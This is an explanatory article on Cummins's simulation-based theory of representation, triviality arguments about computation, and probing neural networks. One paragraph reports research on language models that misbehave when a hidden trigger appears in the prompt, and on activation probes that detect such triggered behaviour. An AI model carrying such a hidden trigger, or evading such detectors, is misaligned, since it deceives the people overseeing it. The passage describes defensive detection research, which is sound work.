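# Simulation-based representation (s-representation) and the underdetermination of what a system's internal states represent

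## What it means for a machine to compute a function and for a state to represent

The philosopher Robert Cummins introduced simulation-based representation, or s-representation, in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989) to explain what makes a state inside a computing system stand for something else. On this account, a state of a pocket calculator stands for the number five because the calculator's states follow the pattern of sums, and that state has five's place in the pattern. What the state looks like and what the calculator's designer meant by it don't matter.

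On this account, the physical facts about a machine seem to leave open what its states represent, because a pattern of changes that corresponds to one set of operations also corresponds to any other set with the same structure. Cummins saw this consequence and did not think it fatal to the account. Philosophers had encountered versions of the problem decades earlier, and researchers now face it again when they try to find out what artificial neural networks, the systems behind present-day AI, represent internally.

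### Functions, and the machines that carry them out

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one output, or value, to each input, or argument. The set of inputs is the function's domain, and the set of outputs is its range. Neither has to consist of numbers. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end and flipping either switch always changes the lamp, the lamp's state is a function of the switch positions. The domain is the four combinations of switch positions, and the range is the lamp's two states, on and off.

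| Bottom switch | Top switch | Lamp | The same row, read as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | even + even = even |
| down | up | on | even + odd = odd |
| up | down | on | odd + even = odd |
| up | up | off | odd + odd = even |

The last column contains a second function, which gives the parity of a sum (whether it is even or odd) from the parities of the two numbers added. If "even" replaces "down" and "off", and "odd" replaces "up" and "on", every fact about the light becomes a fact about sums. A one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves their relations or operations in this way is an isomorphism. It is easy to make the mapping one-to-one, because the two switch positions just need different partners, as do the two lamp states, but preserving the operation is harder. If we swap only the lamp's partners, so that "off" goes with "odd", the mapping is still one-to-one,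 but the first row becomes "even plus even is odd", which is false.

The light satisfies the function in the first three columns, because that function's inputs and outputs are states of the light. It cannot satisfy the function in the last column, because evenness is a property of numbers, and a number is not a state of any device. In *Interpretational Semantics*, the chapter that sets out his account, Cummins calls the looser relation instantiation. A system instantiates a function when it satisfies another function whose inputs and outputs we can interpret as those of the first. An interpretation is a mapping from the system's states to what people take them to stand for. A calculator instantiates addition by satisfying a function from button presses to displays, and the light instantiates the addition of parities in much the same way.

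A system computes a function when it satisfies that function by executing a program. It goes through a series of steps, simply satisfying each one, and the result of each step causes the next. Cummins compares this to following a recipe for hollandaise, in which a cook turns eggs into sauce through small operations the cook can already perform. A set mousetrap, in his example, satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without computing anything. The staircase light is closer to the mousetrap, because no chain of intermediate results connects the switches to the lamp.

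### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical state that represents, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for AI researchers, uses the map to clear up a confusion over the word "feature". In a 2020 paper on image-recognising networks, Chris Olah and colleagues mostly use "feature" for something inside the network, such as a curve detector, but occasionally for something in the picture, such as a dog's head. The first use goes with the question of which part of the network does the representing, and the second with the question of whether the network represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things.

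A theory of representation also has to meet some constraints that *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) lists as widely agreed. Representation is asymmetric, in that a map represents a city but the city does not thereby represent the map. Representations can also be wrong, as when someone takes a white wall to be red. Isomorphism alone meets neither constraint, because it is symmetric and because a mapping that fails in even one row is not an isomorphism, so there can be no mistaken isomorphisms. Anyone who wants to build representation out of shared structure therefore has to add something to it.

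Cummins rejected three established theories of what determines a state's content, at least as explanations of representation in computing systems. According to the resemblance theory, a state represents what it resembles, as a picture shares properties with its subject. According to the covariation theory, a state represents whatever regularly causes it, as when movement in front of a frog activates certain cells in its visual system. According to the theory of evolved or learned function, a state represents the condition that explains why states of its kind persisted. A bee's dance, for example, represents the location of flowers because earlier dances led bees to food. Cummins granted that his own proposal amounts to a version of a fourth theory, on which content depends on the state's role within the system.

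### Neural networks, activations and probes

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs are good enough. Engineers therefore decide how a network learns but not what it learns, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

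A very small network can do the work of the staircase light. Write 0 for "down" and "off" and 1 for "up" and "on", and call the two switches *x* and *y*. Two internal units are enough:

*a* = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*b* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

output = *a* − 2*b*

With both switches down, the activations of *a* and *b* are 0 and 0. With one switch up they are 1 and 0, and with both up they are 2 and 1. The outputs are then 0, 1 and 0, which match the table. Researchers treat such a list of activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so here the space is a plane. In a large language model, the space for a single layer has thousands of dimensions, and nobody can tell just by looking at the points how they relate to the input.

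Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable, such as a word's grammatical category, from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the variable's value, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple classifier to predict the value from those activations alone. They then test the classifier on new inputs. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on wav2vec2-base, a speech-processing network, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Both figures are from the layer with the highest accuracy for that variable, and both weight every class equally.

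Such a score shows that the information is present, but it is weaker evidence about what the network represents. *Beyond Decodability* illustrates one reason with grammar. Words are correlated with their grammatical categories, so a probe for category may be detecting which word it is and getting the category as a by-product. Barez and colleagues also stress that a successful probe does not show that the network itself uses the information the probe extracts.

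Neither gap matters for some purposes, such as detecting misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied language models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers averaged the activations for short dialogues in which the model answers "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, did the same for dialogues in which it answers "no", and took the difference as a direction in activation space. The position of a new activation along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. This makes the method an excellent alarm, but the result is weak evidence about where the network represents its own misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to the distance between the two groups of activations,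 which is so large that many other directions would also have separated them.

Researchers' use of "represents" varies accordingly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) contrasts the ordinary engineering sense, an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation, with the philosopher's sense, in which a state must also play the right kind of role in the system. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions. In the loosest usage, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. This usage settles very little about content, because a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. A stricter usage requires the information to be in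 a form that the rest of the system could readily use. The retina's signals do not represent the identity of objects in this sense, because they need much further processing before a simple reader could extract that information.

In the strictest of these usages, the system must use the state. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature requires it both to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour that involves the concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) requires that the state carry information, that the system use the state, and that the state be able to misrepresent.

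### Content, algorithm and location

A finding about the small network's internal states may tell us less about their content, or what they stand for, than it seems to. Unit *a* takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and we would conclude from a probe that it represents the number of raised switches. But if we read the switches as the parities of a pair of numbers, the same unit gives how many of the pair are odd.

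Two people could agree on the content and still disagree about the algorithm, the steps the system goes through. The network might count the raised switches and subtract two when both are up. Or it might check whether at least one switch is up, check whether both are, and light the lamp when the first is true and the second is false. Both descriptions give the right outputs, and each step in either description corresponds to something in the activations. In the second description, it matters only whether *a* is zero or more than zero.

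It can also be unclear where in the system a given step or content is located. The count of raised switches is in *a*, but it is also in *b* and the output taken together, since the output plus 2*b* always equals the count. In a network this small, the wiring at least shows that *a* comes before the output. A large network has far more combinations of units, and it is much harder to tell which of them matter.

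Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where they say that an explanation of a network needs a "what" and a "where". In their example of a network that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part confirms that there are four right angles. That sequence of steps is the algorithm (the "what"), and its location (the "where") is given by which groups of units carry out each step. One could settle both the algorithm and its location without settling the content of the early units, which might stand for edges of objects or only for jumps in brightness.

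### Underdetermination

When all the admitted facts fit several incompatible descriptions, they underdetermine which description is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a textbook example in which you spent ten dollars on apples and oranges, with apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. These facts rule out your having bought six oranges, but they fit one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and two other mixed baskets.

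Looking in the basket would settle the question. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes underdetermination by the evidence someone happens to have from underdetermination by all possible evidence. The staircase light's wiring is fully known, yet the light instantiates both the addition of parities and multiplication. If "down" and "off" stand for 1 and "up" and "on" for −1, the last row of the table becomes −1 × −1 = 1. Further measurement of the light will not favour either reading. One might say that a staircase light represents nothing, that it represents both, or that what counts is what people use it for, but each answer already relies on some theory of what representation is.

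The issue is pressing for neural networks because people want to know what these systems represent and cannot rely on what a designer intended. If all the physical facts about a system fit several incompatible accounts of what it represents, what algorithm it runs, or where either is located, does it have real internal representations? And how much does the answer depend on the theory of representation used to look for them?

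## Early arguments that structure alone fits almost anything, 1928 to 1996

The staircase light has a definite structure, but more than one set of contents fits it. Several philosophers have made a more extreme claim, that an object fits any structure as long as it has enough parts or passes through enough states. If they were right, shared structure would be useless as a basis for representation, because every object would share every structure. Cummins's 1989 account, on which representation is a by-product of simulation, appeared a year after Hilary Putnam's version of the argument and a year before John Searle's. The first version is much older and does not involve computers.

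### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series corresponding to the pitches, but not what those causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Max Newman found this view attractive and compared such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. But he also argued that if we know only structure, we know almost nothing.

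Newman counted two collections as having the same structure when they are isomorphic, even if the corresponding relations are nothing alike. In his example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The drawing has the same structure as the group, with "joined by a line" in place of "acquainted with".

Suppose acquaintance among four people forms a ring, so that each person knows exactly two of the others. Four people make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, and only three of them are rings. Learning that acquaintance forms a ring in this group is therefore informative.

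Suppose we learn only that some relation arranges a spoon, a stamp, a shoe and a bell in a ring. We have learned nothing, because we could have made up such a relation ourselves. It could hold between spoon and stamp, stamp and shoe, shoe and bell, and bell and spoon, and between no other pairs. On Russell's own definition, a relation is the class of pairs (or longer groups) that satisfy some condition, and "is one of these four pairs" is a condition. The other 63 patterns exist among these objects for the same reason. We can do the same for a collection of any size by pairing its members with those of something that has the desired structure and copying the relation across. This fails only if the numbers of members don't match, so the claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure tells us at most how many things there are.

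Newman also answered the objection that the relation between spoon and stamp is fictitious, meaning that its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. His answer used another set of four. Suppose we know one structure of four events and use their places in it to name them *a*, α, β and γ. We want a relation that links *a* to each of the others but doesn't link the others among themselves. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it isn't fictitious in this sense. It is trivial, but to exclude it we would have to demand an important relation, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they relate.

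Newman's solution was to specify the relation. If we know directly what it is for two events to be causally next to each other, we learn something by discovering the structure that relation gives them. But we then know something besides structure, so Russell's division between known structure and unknown quality no longer holds in its strict form.

### Putnam's theorem

A machine seems to provide the relation that Newman found missing, since some of its states cause others. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that this doesn't help if we are free to choose what counts as a state. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mind consists in a pattern of causal relations among states, which a computer might share with a brain. His argument concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule that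 gives the next state for each one. The simplest kind has no inputs. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes the theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings affect, such as a rock.

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, lays out Putnam's construction, which assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam defended this assumption by noting that every ordinary object is exposed to gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks. The automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam's example covers seven minutes, but the four steps in Sprevak (2012), *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, are enough to illustrate the construction.

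| Time | Region the rock is in | Grouped state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | *r*₁ | *a* (*r*₁ or *r*₃) | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | *r*₂ | *b* (*r*₂ or *r*₄) | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | *r*₃ | *a* (*r*₁ or *r*₃) | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | *r*₄ | *b* (*r*₂ or *r*₄) | B |

The region *r*₁ contains every total state the rock passes through in the first minute, *r*₂ contains those of the second minute, and so on. No total state recurs, so the regions don't overlap. We define *a* as the state of being in *r*₁ or *r*₃, and *b* as the state of being in *r*₂ or *r*₄. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock runs through A, B, A, B. To get the sequence A, B, C, A instead, we would group *r*₁ with *r*₄ and leave the other two regions on their own.

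Chalmers didn't rely on the common objection that "*r*₁ or *r*₃" is an arbitrary list of conditions rather than a real state, because it is hard to find an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Newman had a similar difficulty with "important" relations.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs: a system realises such an automaton if it gives the right outputs. Chalmers imagines one automaton that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. By Putnam's argument, anything that realises the first also realises the second. Internal organisation would then add nothing to behaviour, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

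### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall is isomorphic to the program's formal structure. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Unlike Putnam, Searle gave no method for finding the pattern. Sprevak attributes the appeal of Searle's claim to the amount of activity in a wall, which typically contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion. But he adds that one could reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Putnam's construction does this for simple automata. Sprevak calls both arguments triviality arguments. Their conclusion is that almost every physical system implements every computation. If so, saying that a brain implements a particular computation explains nothing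 about the brain.

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations among program states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem was that being a computer isn't a physical property. We define carburettors by their physical effects, so they can't be made out of just any material. But we define computers by an assignment of 0s and 1s to physical states, and someone has to make that assignment. Searle concluded that we assign computational states to the physics rather than discover them in it.

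### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers tried to supply the tighter definition. On his account, a system implements an automaton only if it would go on to state *b* whenever it was in state *a*, however it got there, so passing through the right sequence of states once is not enough. The rock fails this test because a slightly different environment at 12:01 could have put it in a state other than *r*₂. Putnam had argued that *a* does cause *b*, since a mathematically omniscient being could deduce the rock's next state from its present state and the conditions at its boundary. But the deduction also uses the boundary conditions during the next minute, and Chalmers objected that this comes close to assuming the answer.

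The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the transitions that didn't occur. Suppose the automaton's rule also takes C to D and D to C, although a run that starts in A never reaches either state. An implementation must still have states that correspond to C and D and would follow this part of the rule. Putnam's construction reproduces only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period.

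Chalmers showed that these two requirements exclude very little. The rock might contain a clock, which reliably ticks through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can then map successive ticks to A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Under this mapping, every transition in the rule is reliable, including those that never occur. Most clocks are steady enough, and marks on a rock can serve as the dial. A similar method works for automata with inputs if the system also records every input it has received. The device that always outputs zero then does implement the prime tester, provided it has such a record and a dial.

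Chalmers blamed these results on the kind of automaton involved, whose states are single labels with no internal structure. He proposed using a combinatorial state automaton instead, in which each state is a list of values, one for each of several parts. A rule specifies how each part's next value depends on the present values of all the parts and on any inputs. A system implements such an automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate physical region and the system's transitions follow the rule for every combination of values.

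An automaton with two parts shows how much this adds. Each part has the value 0 or 1, and the parts swap values at every step. If it starts at (0, 1), it alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the A, B, A, B pattern again. To find this automaton in the rock, we might divide the rock into a left half and a right half. The left half's condition in the first minute then counts as 0, and so does the right half's condition in the second minute. A rock with both conditions at once would be in the state (0, 0), and by the swapping rule it would have to stay there. The rock was never in that state between 12:00 and 12:04, and Putnam's construction doesn't determine what it would do if it were.

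The number of these constraints grows quickly as a system gains parts. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which Chalmers wrote in 1993 and published in 2012, gives the example of an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the system must reliably move from each one to the correct next state. There is no reason to think that the molecules of a wall meet the constraints for running Wordstar.

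The definition still has gaps, though they don't make it any more plausible that a wall runs a word processor. Chalmers found that a false implementation can satisfy it if every part stores the complete history of all the parts. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so nobody will ever encounter one. Chalmers still thought that a correct definition should exclude it in principle, and left the problem open. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones they were meant to exclude. Sprevak also argues that the account doesn't stop the triviality arguments.

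The requirement of separate regions matters most for later work on neural networks. Chalmers suspected that it was too strict, because ordinary computers move stored values from one place in memory to another as space frees up. Yet if any property of the whole system can count as a "part", a combinatorial automaton is no harder to implement than an automaton with unstructured states. The 2025 proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, under certain assumptions, relies on this kind of freedom over what counts as a part.

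### Structure without content

Triviality arguments therefore bear on representation as well as computation. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out, what a state represents depends in part on its role in an algorithm, so if we are too generous about which algorithms a system implements, we may end up with too many claims about what it represents. A stricter definition of implementation rules out some of these claims. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) further propose that the states in the mapping must be the system's own, meaning that each group of physical states we treat as one state must affect how the system behaves and responds to disturbance.

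A system will usually implement several computations at once, however strict the definition of implementation. Chalmers accepted this and denied that there is a privileged mapping from a physical object to "the" computation it performs. A desktop computer, for example, runs a text editor and a clock program, along with the many smaller computations that make them up. Whether a system implements a particular computation is still an objective matter, and any given system implements very few of the possible complex computations.

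Chalmers deliberately left content out of his definition of implementation, so the definition doesn't tell us what a system's states are about. He wanted computation to help explain the mind, and he thought content was too poorly understood to build into the foundations. A physical system can implement an automaton that has no sensible interpretation, such as one whose rules someone picked at random, as faithfully as it can implement a calculator.

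Chalmers's standard doesn't settle how to read the states of the staircase light. The switches are in separate places, and the wiring would produce the right result for all four combinations, even one that nobody ever tried. So the light has the structure in the table by Chalmers's standard as well as by Newman's, and we didn't invent that structure by grouping its states cleverly. Yet the readings as parities and as 1 and −1 both still fit, because they preserve the same causal relations among the light's states. Chalmers expected content, like computation, to depend on causation. But causal relations can decide between the two readings only if they include relations to something beyond the switches and the lamp.

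## Cummins's 1989 account: representation as a by-product of simulation

Chalmers left content out of his definition of implementation. A few years earlier, Cummins had asked what content would have to be for computation to explain anything about the mind. He was concerned with the computational theory of cognition, then the orthodox position in cognitive science, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in a computer program. Its supporters took it for granted that the symbols stood for things. Cummins accepted that a science may use a notion it can't yet explain, but he thought the theory would be badly founded if no account of representation turned out to be consistent with it.

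Cummins asked what it is for any state to represent something. He kept this apart from the empirical question of which brain states do the representing, and whether they are more like symbols in a program or patterns of activation. He compared his question to asking what space must be if general relativity is true. The answer might vary from theory to theory, and he thought it naive to assume that neuroscience, computational psychology and everyday talk about beliefs all rely on the same notion of representation.

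This framing gave Cummins specific reasons to reject the rival theories. On one rival theory, a state represents cats because cats regularly cause it. But according to the computational theory, a perceptual system's states reliably go with cats only because the system uses a great deal of stored knowledge to work out what is causing the light at the eye. Stored knowledge consists of representations, so the explanation is circular. A theory that appeals to evolutionary history conflicts with the computational theory's claim that two systems with the same formal structure have the same cognitive capacities, whatever their pasts. In an earlier chapter, *Mental Representation and Meaning*, Cummins also considered whether a state might mean what someone intends by it, as a word arguably does. But nobody uses the intermediate data of their own visual system with any intention, and imagining small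 agents in the head who do doesn't help.

### The adding machine and the Tower Bridge

Because numbers are not states of any machine, *Interpretational Semantics* explains how a machine can add by starting with what it literally does. Someone presses "clear", "2", "+", "3" and "=", and the display shows "5". Let *x* be a sequence of presses, *y* a display, and *g* the function that takes each sequence to the display it produces. The machine satisfies *g*. Now let *I* be an interpretation that assigns a pair of numbers to each sequence and a number to each display. The machine instantiates addition if there is an *I* such that

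*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*)

In the example, *I*(*x*) is the pair 2 and 3, whose sum is 5, and *I*(*y*), the number assigned to the display, is also 5. Because of the "if and only if", two different displays can't both stand for five. Cummins also required that if someone pressed the buttons for any two numbers, the display for their sum would normally follow. This requirement therefore covers sums that nobody ever enters, much as Chalmers's later definition covers unused transitions.

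Cummins called this the Tower Bridge picture, after the bridge in London, which has one span high above another and a tower at each end. The upper span is addition, which takes the pair 2 and 3 to 5. The lower span is *g*, which takes the button presses to the display. The towers are the interpretation, with one connecting the presses to the pair and the other connecting the display to the sum. From the button presses, we can go up the first tower and across the top, or across the bottom and up the second tower. The equation holds when both routes always lead to the same number.

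An engineer can explain the lower span completely without mentioning numbers, by describing the program the machine executes and the parts that carry out each step. This explains why certain presses lead to certain displays, but we also need the towers to explain why the machine adds.

### No further fact

Cummins denied that the display's looking like a 5 contributes anything to what it represents in the machine. He imagined a machine with crossed display wires. Suppose it lights up "8" whenever it would have lit up "5", and the other way round. Pressing 2 + 3 now produces "8", and 4 + 4 produces "5". If we read the figures as usual, both answers are wrong. But we can find a mapping that satisfies the equation, on which the figure "8" stands for five and the figure "5" for eight. We could deal with mislabelled buttons in the same way. He added that calling a display scrambled only makes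 sense if its states have a meaning in the machine apart from what the figures conventionally mean to us.

Cummins also imagined archaeologists digging up an adding machine. They might know from documents what it is and make it run by turning a handle, but they can't tell how to enter a number or read a result. Once they find an interpretation under which its changes of state are sums, they know both how to use the machine and what its states represent. Cummins insisted that there is no "further fact" to discover. He allowed that in one sense the machine adds because it represents numbers, but thought it more important that it represents numbers because it adds.

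The crossed wires are a good argument that labels are not the source of content. They are weaker evidence that the pattern of changes is enough to fix content, because we know from the start that the machine adds. Archaeologists without the documents would have to work out both the function and the mapping, and the equation requires only that some suitable interpretation exists. Cummins allowed only what he called direct interpretations, in which the machine rather than the interpreter does the computing, but he admitted that he couldn't define them.

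Someone with Searle's view of computation might also accept everything about the wires and still say that the display means five only to people who want sums. Cummins would answer that the mapping exists whether or not anyone has found it, so the archaeologists don't make the machine an adder by learning to read it.

### Galileo's triangle

Cummins also found this kind of representation outside computers, in Galileo's proof of a theorem about motion. Galileo proved that two bodies travel the same distance if one speeds up from rest at a constant rate, reaching speed *v* after time *t*, and the other moves at a steady speed of *v*/2 for the same time.

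In the diagram, a vertical line represents time, and horizontal lines drawn from it represent the speed at each instant. The accelerating body's speed increases steadily from zero, so its lines fill a right-angled triangle of height *t* and base *v*. The lines for the body moving at constant speed fill a rectangle of height *t* and base *v*/2. Each figure has an area of *vt*/2, which is also the distance each body travels.

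Suppose the accelerating body reaches 20 metres per second after four seconds, while the other moves at a constant 10. After one second the accelerating body is moving at 5 metres per second, 5 slower than the other. After three seconds it is moving at 15, which is 5 faster. Every shortfall in the first half has a matching excess in the second, so both bodies cover 40 metres. Galileo reasoned this way in the original proof, which *Discorsi Propositions* gives in Latin and English. He pointed out that the part of the rectangle outside the triangle is equal to the part of the triangle outside the rectangle.

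The diagram's lines stand for times and speeds, and its areas stand for distances. It doesn't show the path of the moving body or otherwise resemble what it represents. According to Cummins, it can represent motion because the laws of geometry constrain the lines and areas in the same way that the laws of motion constrain times, speeds and distances. If we double the triangle's height and keep its base, its area doubles. Likewise, a body that takes twice as long to reach the same speed goes twice as far. In the Tower Bridge picture, nature is the upper span here and geometry is the lower one.

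Cummins wrote that Galileo stipulated this interpretation. But in the proof, Galileo labels the distance separately, as *CD*, and argues from the collected speeds without saying that an area stands for a distance. This hardly damages Cummins's argument, since he distinguished intending to represent something from succeeding, and the areas vary with the distances whether or not Galileo stipulated the interpretation.

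### S-representation

In Cummins's account, one function simulates another if it tracks it, perfectly or roughly, under a fixed interpretation. The states and symbols involved then s-represent whatever the interpretation pairs them with, and Cummins thought one might almost call this an artefact of the simulation. He considered the notion uncontroversial in mathematical modelling, where a parabola represents the path of a projectile in this sense and a graph represents a set of data. He then argued that the states of computers represent in the same way.

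S-representation comes in degrees, because a model can represent its subject more or less well, and statisticians have methods for measuring how well. What a model represents can also differ from what someone meant it to represent. A linear equation doesn't represent how distance increases with time in free fall, even if the person who wrote it believed it did.

Programmers make the same kind of mistake. Suppose someone writes a program to play bridge and says that one of its data structures, which contains the symbol "Kclubs", represents the opponent's hand. If the program fails radically, Cummins held, the data structure doesn't represent the hand and "Kclubs" doesn't represent the king of clubs, except to the programmer. The fault may be in the rules that operate on the data structure, and correcting them could make the data structure represent the hand without any change to the data structure.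 What a symbol represents therefore depends on the processes that have access to it as well as on the symbol. It is often hard to say whether a programmer should change the data or the rules, just as it is with which part of a poor model is at fault.

S-representation is also relative to a target, the function or domain against which we assess the simulation. A linear model might fit one system better than another, but Cummins thought that asking which system it "really" represents was a misunderstanding. If he is right, the question of what a machine's states represent is incomplete until someone specifies a target.

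### Misrepresentation as imperfect simulation

Cummins requires only a rough match between the two structures, because requiring a perfect one would rule out misrepresentation. He imagined a computer that solves problems in mechanics using Galileo's geometry. It would do well under some conditions and badly under others, and no adjustment within that geometry would fix all its errors. We say that such a system misrepresents motion because it is much better than its competitors were and we know how to improve it. If it were bad enough, we would say it didn't represent motion at all, and on Cummins's account there is no sharp line between the two cases.

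One might object that a symbol must represent something before it can represent it wrongly, just as a speaker must pick someone out before saying something false about them. Cummins replied that this objection assumes that representation is all or nothing. A symbol in a simulation has a subject only because the processes acting on it keep it roughly in step with that subject, so there is no earlier stage at which it acquires one.

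A mechanical adding machine with three number wheels shows that whether a system misrepresents something depends on which function it is taken to simulate. If someone adds 1 to 999, the wheels roll over to 000. This misrepresents one thousand as zero if the function is addition, but it is correct if the function is to add and then drop the thousands. Cummins accepted the same result for Galileo's diagram, which represents motion imperfectly and plane figures perfectly.

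Because mistakes can be redescribed in this way, theories that tie content to causes face what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If horses on dark nights sometimes cause the state that cows usually cause, perhaps the state represents "cow or horse" and is never wrong. Cummins thought his own account escaped this problem, because a perfect simulation of one function can still be an imperfect simulation of another, and only the simulation of addition matters when we explain how a machine adds. On his account, however, a mistake is never a fact about the machine alone, since the three-wheeled machine is wrong about 999 + 1 only relative to a choice of function.

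Cummins later gave a different account of error. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) describes a chess program that is looking a few moves ahead. It needs to represent the position after those moves, but it represents a slightly different position, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects a safe line of play. The target is the position that the program needs to represent at that step, the content is the position that it actually represents, and the error is the mismatch between them. "Target" here means what a single representation is for on a particular occasion, rather than the function that a whole system simulates.

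For this to work, content must not depend on what the system uses the representation for. Another chapter of the same book, *More about Error*, gives a reason to distinguish accuracy from usefulness. A field mouse has to recognise hawks quickly, so a fast system that never misses a hawk but mistakes many crows for hawks may serve it better than a slower, more accurate one. If we defined a correct representation as one that works well, we couldn't say that the mouse benefits from a system that makes more mistakes. Cummins concluded that any theory that equates meaning with use must be wrong. This seems to rule out his 1989 account, because it made what a symbol represents depend on the processes that use it.

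### Representation and the content of thoughts

The computational theory that Cummins examined in 1989 holds that thinking can be explained in the same way as adding. The upper span would be a function from premises to the conclusions that follow from them, and the lower span would be a program. Under the right interpretation, the program's manipulation of symbols would be reasoning. Someone would first have to specify the function independently of any machine, and Cummins suspected that nobody could do this for many kinds of thinking.

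Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the computational theory, held roughly that the symbols in such a program have the same contents as a person's beliefs. On his view, to believe that it is raining is to have a symbol that means "it is raining" stored in the part of the mind that supplies premises for inference. Cummins objected to building this view into the notion of representation from the start, though he didn't claim it was false. His reasons were that it is a bold empirical theory and that much of the research that relies on representation isn't about beliefs. A program that analyses the grammar of sentences builds many data structures that nobody would take for the contents of beliefs, and a calculator represents numbers without believing anything.

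A system can also have information for which it has no symbol. When a word processor searches for a word, it checks the second letter only if the first has matched. While checking the second letter, it has the information that the first matched, but it stores this nowhere. Similarly, someone who follows directions such as "turn right at the first stop sign after the barn" will reach Cummins's house and in that sense knows where he lives, without representing its location. Beliefs might turn out to be more like this than like entries in a list.

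Another reason for the separation comes from Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. An exact duplicate of you on that planet has beliefs about the other liquid, though you both perform the same computations. Cummins accepted that the beliefs differ, but he took the computational theory to explain capacities that a system could still have in radically different surroundings, and you and your duplicate share all of these.

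The philosopher William Ramsey supports the separation on other grounds. In *Representation in classical computational theories* (2007), he argues that equating computational symbols with beliefs has made it look doubtful that the symbols represent anything. Searle could object that the symbols lack what is essential to thoughts, and the philosopher Stephen Stich could object that beliefs have no place in a serious science of the mind. To avoid such objections, Ramsey starts, as Cummins did, by asking what role representation has to play in computational explanations.

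### Why not say that content is functional role?

According to functional-role theories, a state gets its content from its place in a network of causes and effects or computational steps. In the version called conceptual-role semantics, the network consists of inferences and other cognitive processes. For instance, a state represents cats if it leads to and follows from other states the way thoughts about cats do.

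Cummins conceded that these theories and his own pick out the same facts. If a brain realises a network of inferences, it simulates that network, and the mapping from brain states to places in the network is an interpretation. The state in the cat position therefore represents cats on his account too. Conversely, any system that simulates the network has states that stand in the required relations, so it realises the network.

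He still thought that functional-role theories explain less. They specify which position in the network makes something a representation of cats, but not why having a position in a network should give it meaning. A theorist who begins with human beings, who obviously think, can skip this question by saying that the right structure is whatever humans turn out to have. Cummins began instead with a function that has cats among its inputs or outputs. If a system simulates this function, one of its states tracks cats, and that is why the state represents them. The function needn't have anything to do with reasoning, so the same explanation covers calculators, whereas conceptual-role semantics doesn't account for systems that don't think.

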